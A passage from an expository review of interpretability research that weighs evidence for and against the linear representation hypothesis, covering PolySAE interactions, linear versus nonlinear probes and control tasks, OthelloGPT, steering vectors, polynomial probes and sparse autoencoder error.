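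Koromilas and colleagues also asked whether the learned interactions merely reflect which latents fire together. The strength of a pair's interaction, computed from the decoder's weights, had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents fired together. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the covariance of two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts. That is a poor baseline, because covariance is calculated from latents firing together. The 0.06 correlation rules out simple copying of frequencies, but it doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, because a decoder with random weights would also score near zero.

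Some of the strongest pairs look meaningful. In "accusations leveled against" a group of generals, the latents for "alleged" and "level" fire together at "leveled", and in a sentence about weight training, the latents for "fitness" and "rail" fire together at "train". To evaluate many pairs, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score them using the typical tokens of each latent and sentences in which both were active. Of 70,000 pairs with appreciable interaction strength, 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching a combined concept. But the researchers did not give the model the effect of the interaction term, so two additive latents that fire together in sensible places would also score well. Scoring a sample of pairs with no interaction strength would show how much the term matters.

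The steering test has a more basic problem because it left out the interaction term. For 27 combined concepts, with 12 prompts each, the researchers added the sum of two latents' linear directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the word for the combination became more likely. PolySAE's vectors raised the target word's rank in 230 of the 324 cases and lowered it in three, and they did better than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder for 21 of the 27 concepts. With the latents for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, GPT-2 named a controversial pipeline "Keystone XL". In the abstract, the researchers credit "learned interaction directions", which the experiment never used. If anything, the result shows that adding two well-chosen directions is often enough, and that GPT-2's later layers can compute the combination.

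### An interaction or one more feature

The linear formula can describe even a cleanly measured interaction if the interaction is counted as another feature. Suppose the activation for a text about Starbucks is c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + e, where e appears only when "star" and "coffee" are both present. If d₃ is the direction of e and c₃ is its length, the same activation is c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃, an ordinary sum of three features, the third of which is "Starbucks". The two formulas give identical activations for every text, so no collection of activations, however large, can be evidence for one over the other.

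Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough dictionary can hold Starbucks as a separate entry and reconstruct activations well, but they object that such a dictionary hides how the concept is made from its parts. Giving combinations their own entries can also make a linear description uninformative about the network. Ten features that can be on or off have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a linear formula with an added feature for each combination can fit any activations.

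*Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (2026) gives an informal argument for expecting networks to store some combinations as features in their own right. An attention head computes its query with a linear map, so it can look for "anger and question" together only if an earlier block has given that combination its own direction. On this view, the combination is correctly described as an interaction when a feed-forward block creates it, and as a feature when the next attention block reads it.

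Varying the strengths of "star" and "coffee" can help narrow down where e comes from. If e comes from their product, its length for strengths of 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 2 and 2 should be in the proportions 1, 2, 2 and 4. A detector that is only on or off would give the same length in all four cases. A feature with a strength of its own, such as how much of the text is about the company, could vary while "star" and "coffee" stay fixed. A linear dictionary can reproduce any of these patterns with the right value of c₃, but it doesn't predict that value. PolySAE's decoder assumes products, and Koromilas and colleagues did not report comparing them with other rules.

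Interventions can instead test whether the network uses e separately from the parts. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) divided a language model's activations into parts that depend on one concept, on two jointly and on three jointly, then deleted or transplanted the joint parts. With only the mean and the three-way part left, the model could do better than with its activations intact, so the three-way part carries what the model needs to answer. At least one two-way part mattered too, since deleting it lowered performance and transplanting it from another domain with the same underlying task recovered much of the loss. But some parts with an orderly geometry were unnecessary for the task. The three-way part also became organised by a fourth variable of the task, D, at the depth where the model began to rely on it, so a defender of the linear formula could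 reasonably call that part a representation of D. PolySAE's steering test could have been an intervention of this kind if the researchers had added the interaction term alone, or removed it while leaving the two latents in place.

The remaining way to compare the two descriptions is by how many parts each needs to reach the same accuracy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* studies a model of the board game Othello, where each of 64 squares is empty, the player's or the opponent's. A linear description needs a direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and contents. A tensor-product probe learns 64 vectors for squares, three for their contents and one map that connects these to the model's activations. If the board can be read as accurately with this probe as with 192 separate directions, those directions follow a pattern that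 a plain list of features leaves out, although the list isn't wrong.

The same kind of argument could apply to PolySAE, which has terms for 134 million pairs but only 3% more parameters. If it matched the reconstruction error of a much larger ordinary dictionary, it would need far fewer parameters. In the main comparison, the two kinds of dictionary have the same number of latents and nearly the same error, so the products show no such advantage. PolySAE does get better probing scores over a range of dictionary sizes, but those scores measure how well individual latents fit human categories.

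## Information that a linear probe cannot read

When a linear probe fails to find a property in an activation, the network may lack the property or may store it in a form the probe cannot read. Three claims about a property are easily confused. A property is present if some function of the activation, however complicated, recovers it. It is linearly readable if a linear map with a threshold recovers it. The network uses it if changing the property in the activation changes what the network does. Linear readability and use each imply presence, but neither implies the other. For example, small recurrent networks used the onion code although linear probes could not read it. In Llama-2-13B, linear probes could read XORs that had no evident use in the model.

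### What a small neural network adds

Suppose an activation (A, B) has two entries, each 0 or 1. A linear probe for their XOR gets at most three of the four cases right, because A and B add. A neural network with two hidden units gets all four:

XOR = max(0, A + B) − 2 × max(0, A + B − 1)

At (0, 0) both terms are zero. At (1, 0) and (0, 1) the first term is 1 and the second is 0. At (1, 1) the result is 2 − 2 = 0.

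By the definition above, XOR is present in this activation, even though the activation stores only A and B, each in its own entry. A nonlinear probe can compute XOR from them even if the network never does. When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, the scores therefore don't show whether the network uses a nonlinear code, as in the onion, or stores the inputs linearly and the probe combines them.

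The problem gets worse as the probe gets more powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example from PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. Its first step multiplies each stretch of 16 measurements by a matrix, usually to give a vector of 128 entries. This keeps all the information in the measurements without computing anything of interest from it. A small neural network trained on these vectors predicts the volatility of the series as well as one trained on any later layer, because it can undo the multiplication and calculate the variance itself. Linear probes improve only after the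 feed-forward block. PatchTST makes its forecasts with a linear map, so the improvement in linear probes is the one that matters for its output.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to tell how much of a probe's accuracy could come from what the probe itself learns in training. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For a control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, ELMo's representations should not encode them, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

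| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a neural network scored 92.3 and a simpler probe scored 89.0. The same network scored 93.0 on the control, so its lead over the simpler probe isn't good evidence for nonlinear information. Hewitt and Liang found that a hidden layer of 10 units, as in the last row, restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual method of restraining probes, did not reliably do so.

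High accuracy on a control task shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the control hardly resembles the linguistic task it is meant to calibrate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked the probes wrongly. Its prompting method scored 74% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe for needing a complicated rule or a lot of data.

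Control tasks have a more serious limitation for studying nonlinear codes, which is that they detect when a probe memorises its labels but not when it computes the property itself. A probe that calculates the variance of 16 measurements applies a rule that works on new data. The random labels in the control task follow no such rule, so the probe does badly on them and its selectivity is high, even though the network never computed the variance.

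A better way to check whether a nonlinear probe is computing the answer itself is to give the same probe the raw input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. In CLIP's early layers, a nonlinear probe recovered much more about spatial relations than a linear one, scoring up to 0.214. But the same nonlinear probe scored 0.218 when given only a list of the caption's words, so CLIP's processing contributed nothing to the gain.

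A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

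### The Othello board

A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can come from the researchers' choice of variable, even when memorisation plays no part. The best-known case is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations but that linear probes did poorly, and for a while this suggested that OthelloGPT represented the board nonlinearly.

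Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. The earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. The new ones classified it as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe and target | First layer tested | Second | Fourth | Best |
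|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The pattern arises because colour is an XOR of ownership and turn. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If the network stores ownership along one direction, that direction means "black" after one move and "white" after the next. A linear probe for colour cannot account for this switch, but a nonlinear probe can combine ownership with the turn, which it can get from the position in the sequence.

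This account also fits the 75% figure. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get roughly three quarters right. Nanda and colleagues found that emptiness is easy to read, with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step.

They also tested whether the network uses the directions the probe found. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which edited activations by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe, reduced the average to 0.12. That method had therefore shown that the network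 uses its representation of the board, but the success of an edit made through a nonlinear probe does not show that the representation is nonlinear.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of feature can decide whether a representation looks linear. This conclusion could be used to explain away any counterexample, since some variable is always linearly readable from any activation. The Othello case is convincing because one change of variable works for every square, ownership is what a player needs to find legal moves, and adding the new directions controls the model's output. The onion code is harder to explain away because the probes there looked for the tokens at each position, which are what the network has to output.

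### Steering towards answers that probes cannot find

Language models have no explicit set of rules from which researchers could guess the right variable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared reading and steering on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 cases. It used function vectors for steering. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without any. Adding it to an activation can make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

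To read the activations before steering, Nadaf applied three decoders. The simplest, known as the logit lens, takes the matrix that converts the model's last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies it at earlier layers. The second, a "tuned lens", first rescales and shifts each entry of the activation. The third is a neural network with 1,024 hidden units, trained separately for each task and tested layer. For most tasks, a case counted as readable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring in more than 10% of examples at the best layer. The neural network also had to outscore a copy trained on shuffled labels by at least 0.05.

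The output map could read 61 cases. The tuned lens could read one more, and the neural network another five. None of the three decoders could read the remaining five. The next table lists the five cases that only the neural network could read, followed by the five that none of the decoders could.

| Model | Task | Output map | Neural network | Shuffled labels | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
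| Llama, base | Capital | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Category of a thing | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, instruct | First letter | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Mistral, instruct | Capital | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Mistral, base | Capitalise | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Llama, base | First letter | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Llama, base | Colour | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
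| Gemma, instruct | Colour | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Mistral, instruct | Colour | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, instruct | Synonym | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Nadaf concludes that the cases recovered only by the neural network are nonlinearly encoded, but the experiment cannot show this because it included no ordinary trained linear probe. The output map is a single fixed linear map built to predict the next token, and the tuned lens only adjusts each entry separately. An answer could lie along a direction that neither picks out. For the first letter in Gemma, where the neural network scores 0.91, a linear probe trained on letters might do as well. Failure of the output map is therefore much weaker evidence of nonlinear encoding than failure of every linear probe would be.

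Three of the five unread cases are colour tasks, which have only about eight possible answers. A decoder that may name ten tokens can list every colour and be right nearly every time without using the activation, and the copy trained on shuffled labels did roughly that. Nadaf was therefore right not to claim success, but when the real and shuffled-label decoders both score near the maximum, the test cannot show that the information is absent either. The neural network failed this control on the colour task in all six models, including base Gemma, where the output map reads the right colour in 73% of examples.

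Synonyms narrowly missed the threshold on the output map, at 0.09. The neural network was a poor detector for many tasks. On past tenses in both versions of Mistral, it scored 0.00 while the output map scored 1.00, probably because Nadaf tested it on words absent from training. Most verbs have their own past tense, so the network had never learned to output the right answers. (Most countries also have their own capital, which makes the score of 0.40 in base Llama hard to interpret.) Testing on new words also changes what the control measures. Hewitt and Liang's version tests the probe on words whose random tags it could have memorised in training. Nadaf's version rules out this memorisation, so the control mainly measures how well a decoder can score by guessing common answers.

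Successful steering does not show that the answer was already there to be read. At the last layer, the output map gives the model's own prediction, so in the cases where steering works but the output map cannot read the answer, the unsteered model seldom ranks the correct token in its top ten. The function vector could prompt later layers to work out an answer that did not exist before. Nadaf favours this explanation and calls function vectors "computational instructions". They work best when added in early layers, often 20 or more layers before the output map can read anything, and they mostly project to irrelevant tokens. His paper is inconsistent about the number of steerable cases that the output map cannot read, giving ten in the main comparison and 14 in the tuned-lens analysis.

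Across 24 pairs of answer classes in five models, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that steering worked better where the concept could be read through the output map, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. This seems to contradict Nadaf's result, but the two studies steer with different vectors. Billa's vector is the difference between average activations for two sets of answers, so it pushes towards a particular token and has to line up with the output map. Nadaf's vector comes from demonstrations of a task and does not have to line up with the output map.

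Billa also measured the "probe gap" in Gemma-2-2B, the gain in accuracy when a neural network corrects the activation before it reaches the output map. The gap was between 0.135 and 0.243 for word transformations, analogies, arithmetic and sequences. For geography it was 0.720, as accuracy rose from 0.280 to 1.000. The model itself answered only 60% of the geography prompts correctly, so the neural network may have learned some of the answers rather than found them in the activation. Billa notes that the output map is one specific projection, so these gaps, like Nadaf's, do not measure how much a trained linear probe would miss.

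### Polynomial probes

Neural network probes are hard to interpret partly because it is unclear what they can compute. If the nonlinear map were unrestricted, researchers could match a network to any algorithm. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which restricted families of nonlinear probes are defensible.

Their argument starts from the fact that an activation's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix, and the output map by its inverse, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If the output map has biases, they can also compensate for a constant vector added to every activation. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, any two models with identical output scores have final activations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant. A probe family should produce the same results on two such models,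 so if it contains a probe for one set of coordinates, it should contain the equivalent probe for the other.

Lee and Kondor also require the probe family to be simple, in the sense that its possible scores form a finite-dimensional vector space. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the trivial family that always returns zero. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case. Degree 2 adds squares and products of two entries, which is enough to compute the XOR of two binary features, A + B − 2AB. To check this, they embedded two binary features in 64 dimensions. On XOR, a trained linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance level, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000.

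A probe limited to a few chosen products of activation entries depends on the coordinates. One such probe, with 50 products, failed completely after a change of coordinates. A complete quadratic probe can be converted exactly to the new coordinates, but it is large, with 296,065 coefficients for an activation of 768 entries. Lee and Kondor therefore use low-rank versions, the smallest of which multiplies two linear readings and adds a linear term.

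The theorem rules out less than it appears to. A neural network probe with a fixed number of hidden units also still works after any change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the change. It fails only the simplicity requirement, since the sum of two such probes may need twice as many hidden units. The low-rank quadratic probes fail that requirement too, although they belong to a larger family that meets it. Lee and Kondor also prove the symmetry only for the final activation, and they acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which would allow other probes.

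The main advantage of a quadratic probe is that we know exactly what it can add to a linear probe, which is products of two linear readings. But it can still compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes on the subject and verb of sentences in three Pythia models, then combined the scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. A linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, while a single product of two scores plus linear terms reached 0.90 to 0.96. Agreement depends by construction on the product of the two words' number features, so the gain shows that the probe could multiply, not that either activation contains a nonlinear code. A full quadratic on the same scores overfitted and reached only 0.82 to 0.87.

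### Gaps between trained probes

Several recent studies compare ordinary trained linear probes with neural networks on the same activations, and most find little difference. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested 19 layers in four audio-language models for information about how speech sounds, as opposed to which words it contains. The neural network's accuracy was between 4.1 points lower and 0.4 points higher than the linear probe's, and 1.0 point lower on average. A neural network can be less accurate because it has more parameters to fit on the same data. In the last layer of CLIP, *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* found that using a neural network instead of a linear probe raised scores slightly, from 0.292 to 0.319 for colour and from 0.066 to 0.086 for spatial relations.

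Other studies report the same conclusions with linear and nonlinear probes. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), both kinds of probe showed that a language model's own activations carry extra information about whether its factual answers are correct, but neither showed this for mathematics. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were somewhat more accurate but did not change the comparison between models or the trend across layers.

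*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) found that the linear probe and the neural network both performed at chance on one protein model, ProtMamba, and that the neural network did modestly better on another, OpenFold. The paper treats a large advantage for the neural network as a sign that the information lies on a curved manifold. That doesn't follow, because in the XOR example two features stored along straight lines at right angles produce the same gap.

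These comparisons are some evidence that nonlinear codes are uncommon for the properties that researchers usually probe. But most are checks on studies that had already chosen linear probes, often for properties that those probes could read well, so they are not a fair sample of what networks represent. A generic neural network used as a probe can also miss a nonlinear code, as one missed the onion code in small recurrent networks.

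## How far trained language models depart from the linear formula

Comparisons between probes don't establish how common nonlinear codes are, but the design of transformers gives some reason to expect linear ones. A neuron in a feed-forward block reads the residual stream with a dot product and writes to it by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the next layer can therefore pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, but not a nonlinearly stored one. This makes linear codes convenient, but a network could still use others.

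### What the architecture requires

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the architecture forces features into linear form. Its theorem covers transformers that generate text one token at a time. It assumes that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that the same parameters apply at every position, and that two components act on the stream as linear maps: the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token, and the part of each attention head that copies information between tokens. Because of the second component, the theorem applies at every layer with attention, not only at the last layer.

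The theorem concerns "communicable" features. A feature f is communicable if several contexts share a value of it and a linear readout behind one of these components, with matrix W, recovers that value:

φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here h(c) is the activation, φ is a fixed vector, and g turns the feature's value into a number. The theorem implies that all the information the activation contains about f lies in the same subspace in every context. To see why, let w = Wᵀφ. The dot product of w and h(c) depends only on the feature's value, so the activations for two contexts with the same value can differ only at right angles to w, which doesn't affect the readout.

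The theorem nearly restates its definition, since it defines a communicable feature as one that a linear map can read and then concludes that a linear map can read it. It doesn't show that the features a network uses are communicable. For example, no linear map recovers the third token in the toy onion code, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't show that activations are generated linearly from features, since the activation (c, c²) satisfies the definition for the feature c but isn't linear in c. Finally, it allows a feature to take up more than one dimension. The bound for a feature with K values is K − 1 dimensions, so the days of the week could take up six, although their circle needs only two.

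Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for features that act through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. Their assumptions also leave out the normalisation that comes before the linear maps.

Their experiment is more informative about what happens without a linear readout. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in some training runs where the model represented the numbers on circles. A transformer can therefore solve the task with a code that a linear probe cannot read well, as long as no later step requires a linear readout. A language model applies a linear readout to its final-layer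 activations, but most earlier activations go on to further nonlinear layers.

Saurez and colleagues also tested trained language models. They took a direction from a word such as "France" and used it to classify phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, this method picked the right country out of five in 83% of cases and the right emotion out of six in 52%. Both figures are for the best-performing attention head, which makes the method look better, and every class tested had a name that could supply a direction. The results support linear codes for some classes of this kind, but the study did not survey what the model represents in general.

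Other theorems derive linear structure from training to predict the next token. Lee and colleagues note that the best-known ones apply only to the last layer, just before the output matrix. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. According to the survey, nonlinear representations turned up most often in the last layer, though only a handful of studies support that. Nobody has explained the mismatch, so the theorems can't account for most of the evidence people cite alongside them.

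### Room for linear codes

Lack of room for all the features a language model needs is not a decisive objection to a linear code. Garg and colleagues prove a bound for linear readout on the order of k² log m dimensions for m features with at most k active. Because the bound is logarithmic in m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With k and the permitted error fixed, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features.

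To prove this bound, we choose the feature directions at random and read each feature with its own direction. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k and no strength exceeds 1, then k active features together disturb any reading by less than ε. In a large enough space, random directions meet the overlap condition with high probability.

The theorem covers a single layer of any network but assumes that the layer's activations are exact sums of fixed directions. It shows that a suitable set of directions exists, but does not show that training finds one or that a real model's features fit the formula.

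The "exponentially many" result also has little bearing on networks of ordinary size. For SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, with about 34 of them active, the formula in the proof gives about 180,000 dimensions. This assumes a permitted error of 0.5, the limit for telling an absent feature from one at full strength. The benchmark has 768 dimensions, and logistic regression still reads its most frequent features well. The theorem guarantees every reading for every possible combination of features, but on typical samples much of the interference cancels out. Real models presumably also rely on typical cases, which the worst-case bounds do not describe.

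### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

The errors of sparse autoencoders come closest to an estimate of how far trained models depart from the formula. If activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, larger dictionaries should capture more of those directions and the reconstruction error should keep falling, but in practice it levels off. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines the remaining error in existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

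The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the reconstruction from the activation x to get the error vector, e = x − â.
2. Fit the linear map B that best predicts e from x. Its prediction, Bx, is the "linear error".
3. Subtract this prediction from e. What is left is the "nonlinear error".

The map was fitted on 150,000 activations from ordinary text and tested on about 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. This share was lower for larger dictionaries, because the predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did.

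The values in the table come from the curves the researchers fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. Each entry is a percentage of the variation in the activations.

| Latents in the dictionary | Total unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| 131,072 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| 1,048,576 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 19 | 6 | 12 |

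"Linear" here describes how the error depends on the activation, not how the network stores a feature, so the last column is not the share of the activation that is nonlinear. Suppose the network represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane of its own, and an autoencoder has no latents for them. The error then contains the whole circle. A linear map can recover the circle by projecting the activation onto that plane, so the missing circle counts as linear error. An interaction term with its own direction would too.

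Conversely, a linear feature can cause nonlinear error. Suppose a feature has one direction and a strength c, and its latent outputs zero when c is below 1 and c otherwise. The error is then c when c is below 1 and zero otherwise, which is not a linear function of c. Sparse autoencoders use thresholds like this, and they also make mistakes when features overlap.

The researchers make the same distinction in an appendix, where they divide the error into three parts: linear features that the dictionary has not learned, a dense part of the activation that no sparse sum describes, and errors that the autoencoder introduces. The dense part could be noise or nonlinear features. They hypothesize that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the autoencoder. If they are right, most of the nonlinear features that an autoencoder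 misses would be counted as linear error.

To check this, they used the autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sparse sums of known directions. They added noise either to the artificial activations, to imitate a dense part, or to the autoencoder's output, to imitate its errors. The estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method can thus separate the two sources when the data resembles a sparse autoencoder's output, but it is less reliable on other linear data, as the earlier failure on random directions showed. The dense part was Gaussian noise, so the check did not include any nonlinear features with their own structure.

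Other experiments confirm that the two kinds of error differ. A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variation unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54%. The first autoencoder's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Restoring either error to the reconstruction improved next-word prediction roughly in proportion to the error's size, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

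The evidence on what causes the nonlinear error is mixed. This error shrinks when the autoencoder may use more latents at once, which suggests that the sparsity limit causes some of it. Replacing the encoder with a slower, more accurate search for the best coefficients lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so weak encoding is not the main cause. The cause could still be a dictionary with slightly wrong directions, too few active latents, or features that directions describe poorly.

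In the paper, a linear map predicts the squared length of an activation almost perfectly, as it would if features were on or off at fixed strengths and at right angles to one another. The researchers call this reassuring, and it seems to favour the linear formula. But the squared length depends mostly on the activation's largest components, so smaller nonlinear features could be present without affecting it much.

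The 12% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the amount of nonlinear structure. All of it could come from the autoencoder, but nonlinear features could also contribute to the linear error, and even to the variation that the autoencoder explains, because a sparse autoencoder can closely reconstruct a curve by using many features that each cover a small part of it.

### What the published cases have in common

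Published cases provide another way to judge how common departures are. In their survey, Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025. Of the papers they classified by use of the hypothesis, 11 give supporting examples, six give counterexamples, and nearly 40 use it as a reason for choosing a linear method.

The cases that support the linear formula include sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, the locations of places, and the relation between a country and its capital. The counterexamples are the onion code, the circles for days and months (in two papers), the number helix, a spiral for the periodic table, and a code that depends on closeness to a central point. The counterexamples cover fewer subjects, and most involve quantities with a natural order or cycle. Linear representations may be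 more common, but the same pattern would also arise if researchers looked for curves mainly where they expected them.

In one study from the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) varied the features systematically. They took pairs such as a country and its capital and tested whether one linear map could turn the representation of the first into that of the second. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data but failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. A failure shows only that one linear map does not fit the relation, so the survey lists these cases as "representation not found". Still, the result suggests that frequent features are more likely to look linear than rare ones.

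The survey turns its demand that each claim name a model, location, feature and dataset into a definition that can fail. The feature comes with a stated measure of error and a tolerance ε, and it is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant vector b satisfy

expected error of (W h(x) + b) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for input x. A second condition covers use: a specified intervention on the representation has to produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

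The definition makes disagreements easier to settle, but it tests only linear readout and use. It does not test additivity or the number of dimensions, so meeting it would not show that a planted-feature testbed resembles the model. It also reclassifies some of the survey's counterexamples. For an ideal weekday circle, let W compute the dot product of the activation with each day's direction. The right day always scores highest, so the feature "which day is it" is linearly represented with no error. If the feature is instead the day's number from 1 to 7, a single linear score cannot match it, because Monday (1) and Sunday (7) are neighbours on the circle. The feature's specification therefore has to include the form in which the probe should return its value.

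### A test of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that the linear formula is true for features they call atomic and check what follows, instead of collecting cases. They postulate that every activation is an exact sum of fixed directions, with at most K of M features active and all strengths zero or positive. They also require that any two different sets of active features give clearly different activations. The postulate is not tied to a particular layer.

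They prove in their first theorem that such a description is essentially unique. If every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in the features' strengths, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with K active features. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. So if the linear formula holds in this strict form, there is a correct dictionary for a sparse autoencoder to find.

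A second theorem predicts that an autoencoder with too few latents will recover the most common features, given some regularity conditions and the right number of active latents. Under the same conditions, a larger autoencoder should keep those features and add rarer ones. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

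The regularity conditions exclude hierarchies, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. A third theorem covers these, but it promises only that latents fire on the right inputs, not that they have the right directions. The dog and the golden retriever from the earlier two-dimensional example show why:

5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = 7.4 × (1, 0) + 3.2 × (0, 1)

Both descriptions use two features that fire on the same texts, so we cannot tell from the activations whether the retriever's direction is (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 1).

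Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

- Features should persist as dictionaries grow. Of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger ones.
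- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15%.
- Large autoencoders should recover both parents and children. For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

Work on the third prediction found, surprisingly, that the feature for words beginning with "a" seemed to break up into features for "ab", "ap" and so on as dictionaries grew, and then returned in the largest ones. This temporary break-up disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so it may have come from too strict a sparsity limit.

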